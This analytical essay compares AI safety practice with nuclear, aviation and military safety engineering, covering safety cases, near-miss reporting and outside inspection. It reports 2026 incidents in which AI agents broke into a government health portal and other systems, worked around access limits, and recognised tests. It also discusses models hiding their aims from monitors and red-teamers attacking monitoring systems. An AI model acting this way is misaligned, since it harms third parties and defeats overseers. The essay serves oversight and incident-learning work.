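Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with short "risk cases" that concentrate on what could go wrong. The Ministry of Defence reviewed the idea and rejected it, according to Feakins and colleagues. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted it for AI in *Safety Cases*, proposing that outside experts write a risk case against the developer's safety case, so that an evaluator hears both sides, as in a trial. They also want regulators to fund these experts, so that at least as much effort goes into the risk case as into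 the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. That is true, but the objection is weak because the ministry's refusal to replace safety cases with risk cases is little evidence about using both. A greater difficulty is that outside experts seldom know as much about a model as its developer does.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose recording doubts in the safety case itself. Authors write each doubt, or "defeater", next to the claim it threatens, along with their answer, so later reviewers can see which doubts they considered. Authors could still choose weak doubts that are easy to refute, so it would be wise to have someone else choose them.

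### Safety cases for AI models

Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments for an AI model's safety into four types:

- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions.
- Control: the model could not do so given the restrictions around it.
- Trustworthiness: the model could do so but would not.
- Deference: a credible AI adviser judges the model safe.

They expected developers to move down this list as models improved. In early 2024 they thought an inability argument was enough, because models then seemed incapable of designing a bioweapon or surviving on the internet by themselves. An inability argument no longer works for hacking. The hospital argued from control, citing its network barrier and log scans, and from trustworthiness, citing the agent's clean record.

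Clymer and colleagues' treatment of rare failures has lasted better. Because testing can miss rare inputs that turn up in use, they ask developers to examine the wider system of models, software and people, and not just a single model. The developer first argues that no one part is likely to cause a catastrophe by itself, then that the parts are unlikely to do so together. For example, an agent that writes a company's software should not also be able to approve and install it. The wider system can then tolerate a failure by one agent, but it may not tolerate the same failure by thousands. Copies of one model are likely to react to the same input in the same way, so many could fail together.

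Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, argued in March 2026 that AI researchers had adopted the term "safety case" but not most of the practice behind it. In their view, an AI safety case is mostly an argument, made at release, that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour and did not find it. Aerospace engineers test engines too, but an engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". A proper safety case would start before training and continue until the developer withdraws the model.

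They sketch a safety argument for two hazards, weapons knowledge and deceptive alignment, with controls during development, at release and afterwards. For weapons knowledge, the developer accepts that it cannot remove every dangerous fact from the training data. It trains the model first to refuse dangerous requests, then to reason about safety rules before answering. A named "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

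Their criticism of timing is sound, especially as companies use models internally long before release. Their sketch is less convincing, because an AI developer often has to train and test a model to learn what a training decision did, whereas an aerospace engineer knows in advance what a thicker turbine blade will do. Much of the evidence for good design decisions therefore comes from the same testing that Feakins and colleagues consider insufficient. They also point out that a tiny chance of human extinction seems to give an infinite risk score, and propose the ALARP rule as a solution. But ALARP lets a developer omit a safeguard only when it costs grossly more than the harm it prevents, and no finite cost can meet that test if the harm is infinite.

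### Anthropic's argument for Claude Mythos 5.2

Frontier developers now publish arguments of this kind. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions at "very low, but not fully negligible". In 2026, Anthropic raised its rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in hacking tests. It kept that rating in November for Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

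The fullest version of the argument is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. It concerns a model that uses its access inside an organisation to do lasting damage, for example by undermining safety research, hiding weaknesses in code or copying itself to outside computers. The company makes eight claims, which run roughly as follows:

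1. The models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to defeat the company's oversight without detection.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about will do little harm on average.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. Severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts will do little harm on average.
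5. Anthropic would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in some contexts.
6. It would be somewhat likely to prevent one from general misalignment that it had missed.
7. Its list of dangers is sufficient.
8. The risk that somebody makes a model misaligned on purpose is low.

Anthropic also names four doubts of its own: covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, relevant behaviour may change suddenly as models grow, models may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and some misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. This is much better practice than in the Nimrod safety case, but naming these doubts does not resolve them. The doubt about tests has grown since August. As cheema notes, test awareness shaped Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5.

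The rating is hard to challenge because it is a word with no number attached, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the move from "very low" to "low" meant twice the risk or a hundred times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk is low, but complains that such ratings are "a function of vibes", with the company collecting data and then deciding by feel whether the model has crossed a line. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the August argument for the research organisation METR, but worked only from the company's own report.

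Some of the evidence also supports less than a reader might think. In April, Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for an earlier model. Three days later, it corrected the report to make clear that testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. The August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This resembles an argument from deference, but Claude's opinion is poor evidence about whether Claude hides its aims.

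The claim about covert capabilities plays the same role in this argument as the offline network did in the hospital's. To show that severe general misalignment is very unlikely, Anthropic offers four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which it trained models to misbehave, an analysis of how it trained the current ones, and its alignment tests. Anthropic judges that each line alone shows such misalignment to be only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so it reaches the stronger conclusion by combining them.

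Invented figures show how much depends on whether they can fail together. Suppose a reviewer starts at even odds, and each line of evidence is five times as probable if the model is well aligned as if it is misaligned. Four independent lines would give odds of 5⁴, or 625 to 1, in the model's favour. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that a misaligned model could hide well enough to produce all four results anyway. The probability of seeing them from a misaligned model is then

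0.95 × 1/625 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.052

and the odds fall to about 19 to 1. Cutting the chance of successful hiding from 5% to 1% would raise them to about 86 to 1, so Anthropic's reviewers would learn most from tests of whether its models can hide.

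## Running an organisation that notices warnings and near misses

A sound safety case can become wrong within a year, because equipment wears out and people change how they work. Piper Alpha still had a written permit system after its staff had stopped following it properly. Managers can discover such problems from near misses, without waiting for an accident, if people report them and others act on the reports. Researchers have argued since the 1980s over whether any organisation can do this well enough to avoid catastrophes.

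### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow took the pessimistic view in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of a study of Three Mile Island. He classified technologies by two properties. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways that operators did not expect and cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people have time to resolve a clash between two departments' rules. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

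At Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel went out when the controls sent the relief valve a signal to close, so the operators thought the valve had closed, but it was stuck open. A paper tag covered another light that would have shown them that valves on the backup water supply were shut. Each fault was trivial, but together they misled the operators about the state of the reactor.

Perrow gave two reasons why better management could not solve this problem. Extra safeguards add parts, which can interact in new ways. Tight coupling and complexity also require opposite kinds of organisation. Tight coupling leaves staff no time to think, so they must carry out drilled orders at once, but complexity produces events that the orders do not cover, so they must improvise. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they are inherent to the system, even if they are rare. He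 wanted governments to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

In *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?*, Hopkins (2001) objected that managers could have prevented even Perrow's main example. Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes, so nothing melted. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned colleagues in writing that the same event at full power could damage the fuel, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

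### High-reliability organisations

Around the time Perrow was writing, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that ran dangerous technology with few accidents, including aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and the power grid. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, explains the five habits that later researchers drew from this work:

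- **Preoccupation with failure.** Staff study every known failure and near miss, and take a quiet period as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
- **Reluctance to simplify.** Managers hire people with different training, so that someone is likely to question the first explanation of an odd event.
- **Sensitivity to operations.** A small group always watches the whole system and checks whether known inputs explain what it is doing.
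- **Commitment to resilience.** Teams practise handling surprises, including forming new teams at short notice.
- **Under-specification of structures.** Decisions go to whoever has the relevant expertise, and anyone can halt work.

The last habit is an answer to Perrow's dilemma, since a crew can follow orders in routine work and let expertise override rank when something looks wrong. In a well-known example, a seaman on the carrier USS *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and commended the seaman the next day.

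The evidence that these habits prevent accidents is weak. The researchers chose organisations with good records and did not check how many organisations with bad records had the same habits. US naval aviation lost 776 aircraft in accidents in 1954 and 39 in 1996, but over those decades the fleet shrank and its equipment improved. For example, the Navy adopted angled flight decks, which let a pilot who misses the landing fly off again without hitting parked aircraft.

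In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues added that some of these organisations were less tightly coupled than they looked. Air traffic controllers keep airliners kilometres apart, so a single mistake rarely causes a collision. The good record of such organisations may be stronger evidence for loosening a system, which Perrow also favoured, than for managing a tightly coupled one.

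### Near misses with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of near misses in the records, even though the arsenal had appeared highly reliable after decades without an accidental launch or nuclear explosion.

On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned this alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving towards the runway with flashing headlights. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey mistakenly reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida because somebody was running a test tape just as a satellite came over the horizon.

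Sagan also found a safeguard that created a new danger. The Air Force kept a bomber circling over Thule in Greenland so that, if the signal from the early-warning radar there failed, the crew could check whether the radar was still standing. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the air base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the radar station and a bomb had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with the station and the bomber at once, just as they would in a Soviet attack.

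Sagan concluded that this history supported Perrow more than the high-reliability school. The military often learned little from its near misses, partly because officers who expected blame played them down and secrecy kept others from hearing about them. Still, somebody caught each error in time, which a supporter of the high-reliability school can cite as a success. Both theories predict near misses without a catastrophe, so this history is weak evidence for either theory over the other.

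The broad versions of both theories are hard to refute because their supporters can explain away contrary cases. If a complex system runs for decades without an accident, a follower of Perrow can say that it has been lucky. If an organisation with all five habits has an accident, a supporter of high-reliability theory can say that it was not a high-reliability organisation. Perrow wrote in 1984 that a meltdown that spread radioactive material was likely within about a decade, and Chernobyl followed two years later. But he later attributed Chernobyl to ordinary management failures, so it did not count as a normal accident.

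Narrower claims are easier to test. *Operationalizing and Testing Normal Accident Theory in Petrochemical Plants and Refineries* (Wolf, 2001) compared American refineries and found that the more complex ones had more accidental releases of hazardous substances. This supports the modest claim that complexity makes accidents more frequent, which is compatible with alert staff making them less frequent. A manager can act on both ideas by simplifying a system where possible and watching the rest closely.

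### Warnings that nobody acted on

The warning after Davis-Besse was one of many that had no effect. Kroll and colleagues argue that in many disasters that look like freak accidents, people inside the organisation knew of the danger beforehand. They give six reasons why this knowledge does not prevent disaster, and find a parallel for each in AI.

| What goes wrong | Example | Parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|
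| Poor perception of risk | Overconfidence in the Therac-25, a radiation machine, led people to discount early injuries to patients | Developers treat benchmark scores as evidence of safety |
| Bad incentives | Business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on the 737 MAX | Staff targets reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers have no veto |
| Permanent rush | Chernobyl's managers delayed a safety test into the night to keep power flowing to factories | Companies describe their work as a race and release test versions as infrastructure |
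| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff found that rising interest rates threatened the bank, then changed the model's assumptions | Companies send research on harms through their lawyers and publicists |
| Safe parts, unsafe system | Chernobyl's operators ran the reactor in ways its designers had not intended | Developers rely on separate filters and guard models |
| Responsibility pushed downwards | Prosecutors charged the safety driver after an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018 | Companies leave a "human in the loop" to take the blame |

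This evidence has a hindsight problem, because investigators usually search for ignored warnings only after a disaster. Suppose a company's staff write down 1,000 safety worries a year, and once in ten years one of those worries correctly describes a coming disaster. Investigators would find a clear warning after every disaster, but only 1 in 10,000 worries would have been such a warning. Managers cannot stop work for every worry, so they need a quick way to sort them.

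Silicon Valley Bank is a stronger example because it does not depend on hindsight. The bank's staff ran the right test, got an unwelcome result and changed the test. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and set off the run that destroyed it.

Kroll and colleagues reject warnings about existential risk from future AI, which they think distract from harms happening now. Their account of how organisations treat bad news does not depend on this view and applies equally well to a company worried about a future catastrophe.

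### Making a concern count

The usual remedy for ignored warnings is a "safety culture", in which people at every level feel responsible for safety and able to speak up. Kroll and colleagues warn that managers cannot install a culture the way they would install an operating system. Appointing an official critic may do little, because in experiments devil's advocates had limited effect when colleagues saw their objections as an exercise. Letting staff object also achieves little if managers can reopen and win every argument, so the organisation has to agree in advance which concerns will settle a decision.

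Engineers who keep large websites running use an "error budget" to decide when to stop releasing new features. A team that promises its service will work 99.9% of the time has an error budget of 0.1%, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If faults use up the 43 minutes, the team stops releasing new features until the service has recovered. Senior managers can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review.

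An AI developer could set a similar budget for near misses. For example, it might agree to suspend its agents' live internet access if they take more than two unauthorised actions per million runs, until engineers have found the cause. The rule would need to count near misses because even one catastrophe would be too many. However, it would also give staff a reason to hide near misses.

Employers often unintentionally discourage reporting. In the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that rewarding workers for having no accidents can make them less likely to report one. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School listed other reasons people stay silent, such as rigid hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative. Edmondson's 1996 study of hospital nursing teams found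 that better-led teams had more recorded medication errors, apparently because their members were more willing to admit them. Judging those teams by their error counts would therefore have penalised the better-led ones.

### How aviation collects near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous clearance from air traffic control. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn TWA's.

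The FAA, the US aviation regulator, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports. The result was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which works in four steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of what happened.
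2. Experienced analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read it. They may telephone the reporter to ask what led to the mistake.
3. The analysts remove names and other identifying details, and return the part of the form with the reporter's name on it as proof of the report. They add many of the accounts to a public database.
4. If they find a hazard, they alert the FAA, the airport, the airline or the manufacturer, which then decides what to change. NASA cannot order a change itself.

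The FAA may not use these reports to punish people. If it learns of a violation another way, it still waives the penalty, provided that the person did not intend the violation, sent the report within ten days and had no other violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names attached.

The system receives about 100,000 reports a year. That total cannot measure danger, because it also rises when people trust the system more. The reports are valuable because they can include details that no radar record shows, such as why a sign confused a pilot.

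Aviation still fails to act on some of its near misses. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, then reviewed records from October 2021 to December 2024. It found 85 occasions, more than two a month, when a helicopter and an airliner had come within about 450 metres of each other horizontally and 60 metres vertically. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, could have checked the same data at any time.

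### The Australian health portal

AI developers also had near misses in 2026. In one, OpenAI asked an AI agent to research medical spending. The company was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent entered part of an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. The dates below come mainly from documents tabled in the Australian parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

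| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and tell the national cyber security centre |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
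| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, makes it public |

The harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (2026), the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". The incident was still a serious warning, because the same behaviour could do far more damage on a computer that controls a hospital or a power station.

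OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the Medicare incident, and found it while investigating a different one. It was searching billions of old agent runs because its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, which became public in July. Without that search, the Medicare incident might have gone undetected.

Notification took at least another 29 days. OpenAI said in a statement to ABC News (*'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says*, 2026) that it had been validating the facts and investigating what information the agent had reached. That work was necessary, but the company could have sent a short warning first and the details later. It eventually emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public and described a "security vulnerability". OpenAI mentioned that one of its models had found the weakness, but the agency's staff handled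 the email as a routine report of a software flaw and spent several days checking that the flaw was real.

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), then called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also criticised the government, whose procedures were designed for malicious attacks. Because officials were unsure how new the incident was, they did not consider its wider implications early.

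OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had introduced new preventive measures (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider compulsory reporting within a time limit. Its acceptance did not yet create a duty to report or set a start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

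### Anthropic's searches and its October report

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to find incidents in old logs. Claude models had entered third parties' systems in four cases during hacking tests, but the company's first search missed one, from January. Staff found it only because they were gathering transcripts to share with METR, the outside research organisation, so arranging for an outside check exposed the gap before METR had started reading.

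Anthropic ran its wider search, of 481 million transcripts, in two stages. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents, or one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. By comparison, Dietterich cites a police force in Wales whose face-recognition cameras raised 2,451 false alarms while correctly identifying 234 wanted people. About 9% of all alerts were correct, so officers could check each one by hand. Nobody could read 9.2 million transcripts, so Anthropic depends on an AI model to recognise misbehaviour by similar models.

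Ecologists have a method for estimating how many fish are in a lake, which can also estimate how many incidents two searches missed. If the searches find *n*₁ and *n*₂ incidents, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is

*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 3 × 4 / 3 = 4

This suggests that Anthropic missed nothing serious. But the formula assumes that the two searches miss incidents independently, and Anthropic designed the second after learning what the first had missed. Both searches also relied on AI to recognise incidents, so they would probably miss the same innocent-looking behaviour. The numbers are also very small. A search by a different company's model, or by people reading a random sample, would be a better check.

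On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases. Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have, and had worked around limits on its access. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the affected sites. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact", but published them anyway, as an organisation preoccupied with failure should. It withheld the names of the organisations and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. An independent body like NASA could collect those details in confidence and pass them on to other developers.

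Anthropic's two main responses match the two theories. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced a program that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The high-reliability school recommends this kind of vigilance, though Perrow would point out that it adds another part that can fail. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that in October the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. That loosens the coupling between a test and the outside world, so a mistake inside the test is less likely to reach anyone else, but it also makes the tests less realistic.

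UK AISI made a similar change after its July test of Claude Mythos 5. It had deliberately given the model internet access, which was standard in its hacking tests at the time, but has since ended the practice. It published its report on 4 August. It could act quickly partly because it was examining 43 runs of its own, whereas OpenAI was searching billions of old ones.

### What AI still lacks

AI developers have one advantage over airlines in learning about mistakes, because a pilot may never report one but an agent's actions are usually logged. However, someone has to search the logs to find the mistake, whereas a pilot often already knows that something went wrong. Developers therefore need good searches as well as willing reporters.

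AI organisations lack a shared vocabulary for incidents. OpenAI spoke of "misaligned model activity" and a "security vulnerability", Anthropic of "unintended model actions" and UK AISI of "unsanctioned" behaviour. Nuclear operators use an international scale with seven levels, on which Three Mile Island is a 5 and Fukushima a 7, so officials in another country can quickly grasp how serious an event is. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) warns that AI incidents are harder to classify because their boundaries are unclear. For instance, a model might copy itself to an outside computer and then do nothing else.

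Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies record in advance how they would respond to particular scenarios. If OpenAI had filed a plan for an agent that entered a government computer, someone would have had to find out whom to call. Nobody has tried such a registry, and a company could file a plan and later ignore it. But writing down a contact takes little effort, and it would have shortened the delay in September regardless of what caused the incident.

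The second gap is the lack of independent investigation. The NTSB decides for itself which evidence to examine after a crash, and it is separate from the FAA, so it can blame the regulator. METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents began with an agreement between the two organisations, and Anthropic assembled the transcripts. Such arrangements can be useful, as the discovery of the fourth incident showed, but they depend on the company's consent.

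AI also lacks an established equivalent of NASA's confidential reports. Whistleblower laws may help an employee who suspects serious wrongdoing, but a near-miss system depends on people routinely admitting small mistakes, including to competitors. An engineer who accidentally connected a test to the internet would need to know that reporting it would not end their career. Kroll and colleagues argue that without such protection, the rest of a safety culture depends on voluntary promises.

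Companies need a different arrangement from individuals. After OpenAI reported the Medicare incident, Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether the company could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). A competitor might conclude that not searching its old logs is safer. Complete immunity would be worse, because a company could take any risk and escape punishment by reporting it afterwards. Aviation's rules suggest a compromise in which prompt reporting reduces the penalty for an honest mistake, but a company loses that protection if it reports late or was deliberately reckless.

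The hardest gap to close between aviation and AI is that AI models change much faster than aircraft. Pilots fly the same type of airliner for decades, so a lesson from one near miss can protect many later flights. The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and by the time Anthropic found it in August, UK AISI had already tested Mythos 5. A lesson about how Opus 4.6 reacts to a particular instruction may be useless for its successors. Lessons about test setup and incident response last longer, because checking that a test is offline before it starts will make any future model safer to test, and knowing whom to call will help a developer handle any future incident.

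## Bringing in inspectors, auditors, regulators and insurers

The Australian government learned that an AI agent had entered its Medicare portal when OpenAI eventually sent an email. Without that email, it might never have known. Older dangerous industries rely less on companies volunteering such information, because outsiders also check their work. These outsiders may be peers from other firms, resident inspectors, auditors, regulators or insurers. How much protection they give depends on what they can see, publish and stop.

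### Review by other companies

The commission that investigated Three Mile Island told the nuclear industry to set its own standards of excellence and police them. US utilities responded in 1979 by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to it. About every two years, INPO sends some 20 people, including staff from other companies' plants, to each site for around two weeks. They watch the operators work, compare what they see with the industry's best practice, and rate the plant from 1 to 5. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the chair of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, considers this process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

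Utilities accepted the reviews because an accident at any plant threatened all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason. After Three Mile Island, companies that had done nothing wrong had to pay for new equipment and training. After Fukushima, Germany decided to close reactors that had never had a serious accident. It also helped that most American utilities sold power in separate territories, so an engineer could teach another company a better method without helping a competitor.

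INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant, so it relies on pressure from peers and insurers. Rees describes an annual meeting where INPO's president showed the chief executives each company's rating by name. The utilities' mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO, and Camacho reports that insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

These pressures were not enough at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO criticised management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent the owner a severe report, and the company's chairman and president soon left. Pressure from other companies helped remove the managers, but only after the regulator had closed the plant.

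The public sees almost none of this work. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential so that staff will speak freely, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold INPO reports from the public.

American plants have improved greatly since 1979, but how much of this is due to INPO is unclear. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one in 1990. Camacho cites MIT research from 1998 that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. However, the NRC imposed many new rules in the same period. Utilities also had a financial reason to improve, because recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, according to an INPO executive.

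The absence of another American meltdown is weaker evidence. US reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island. If the risk had stayed at the 1975 study's estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, there would have been an 80% chance of seeing none in that time.

INPO has also missed serious dangers. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a valve had stuck as one later did at Three Mile Island, found that leaking acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had been growing for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed. Fukushima's operator belonged to an international association that used similar reviews, which concentrated on how staff ran a plant rather than on whether its design could survive a tsunami. Reviewers from the same industry may overlook the same dangers as the people they review, which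 is another kind of common-cause failure.

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws eight lessons from voluntary schemes in aviation and nuclear power, and concludes that such schemes could serve an important function for AI by using the companies' own expertise and resources. In an October 2026 opinion piece, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj offers nuclear self-regulation as a blueprint. Bhardwaj calls AI companies, like nuclear utilities, hostages of one another, because if one pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow. That dependence gives AI companies a reason to race, whereas the utilities' dependence gave them a reason to inspect each other. Bhardwaj also expects a disaster to damage the whole industry's reputation, which is closer to the nuclear case. But AI developers compete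 for the same customers, and a reviewer from a rival company could learn secrets worth billions.

INPO is struggling to recruit companies with a Silicon Valley background. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a US government programme to start up new kinds of reactor had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to another said it was "too early" to commit fully. The NRC also plans to reduce its inspections, citing the industry's strong safety culture. At Peach Bottom, the owner's managers left only after the NRC had acted, so a weaker regulator could also make INPO less effective.

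### Inspectors inside the company

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has normally kept at least two resident inspectors at every site with a working reactor. Its rules give them the same access as regular plant employees. It limits how long they stay at one site, so they don't get too close to the staff, and it publishes their findings. If they discover a serious danger, the NRC can order a shutdown.

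Large banks have resident examiners too. Anthropic used them as a comparison in October 2026, when it gave six people from METR, the non-profit evaluator, similar access to its own work. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company let them in because it wants to account publicly for its decisions, but some of the evidence is commercially sensitive or would be useful to malicious people. The team received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

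Dmytro Syzov's article for InternetUA (2026) describes the terms in more detail. METR's team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

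OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published in November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will work inside OpenAI to investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control. They will look at training, tests and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

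| Outsider | Can see | Can publish | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO review team | The plant and its staff at work | Nothing to the public | Nothing directly, but the NRC and insurers can act |
| NRC resident inspector | Whatever plant employees can | Inspection reports, without security-sensitive details | The NRC can close the plant |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors can | Its own assessments, with narrow redactions | Nothing |
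| OpenAI's assessors | Whatever their agreed scope covers | Their own findings, with redactions and possible delays | Nothing |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise, but considers the four organisations credible and their investigations valuable. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research may explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to tell whether Apollo found no problems or lacked the access to look for them.

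Outside assessors have already produced findings that the companies had not published. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One fault was the company's reliance on a small staff survey whose questions and framing gave little information about the overall risk. METR also reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

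A second review of Anthropic shows how access to private documents can reveal uncertainty missing from a public report. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a true figure above two as plausible. Readers of the public report alone could not have known how close the estimate was. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The difference matters because a doubling in the pace of AI progress is part of Anthropic's own threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but judged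 it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Letting outsiders in also creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator with employee-like access to several developers would be a more attractive target, so it needs security as good as the developers' own.

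### The risk of capture

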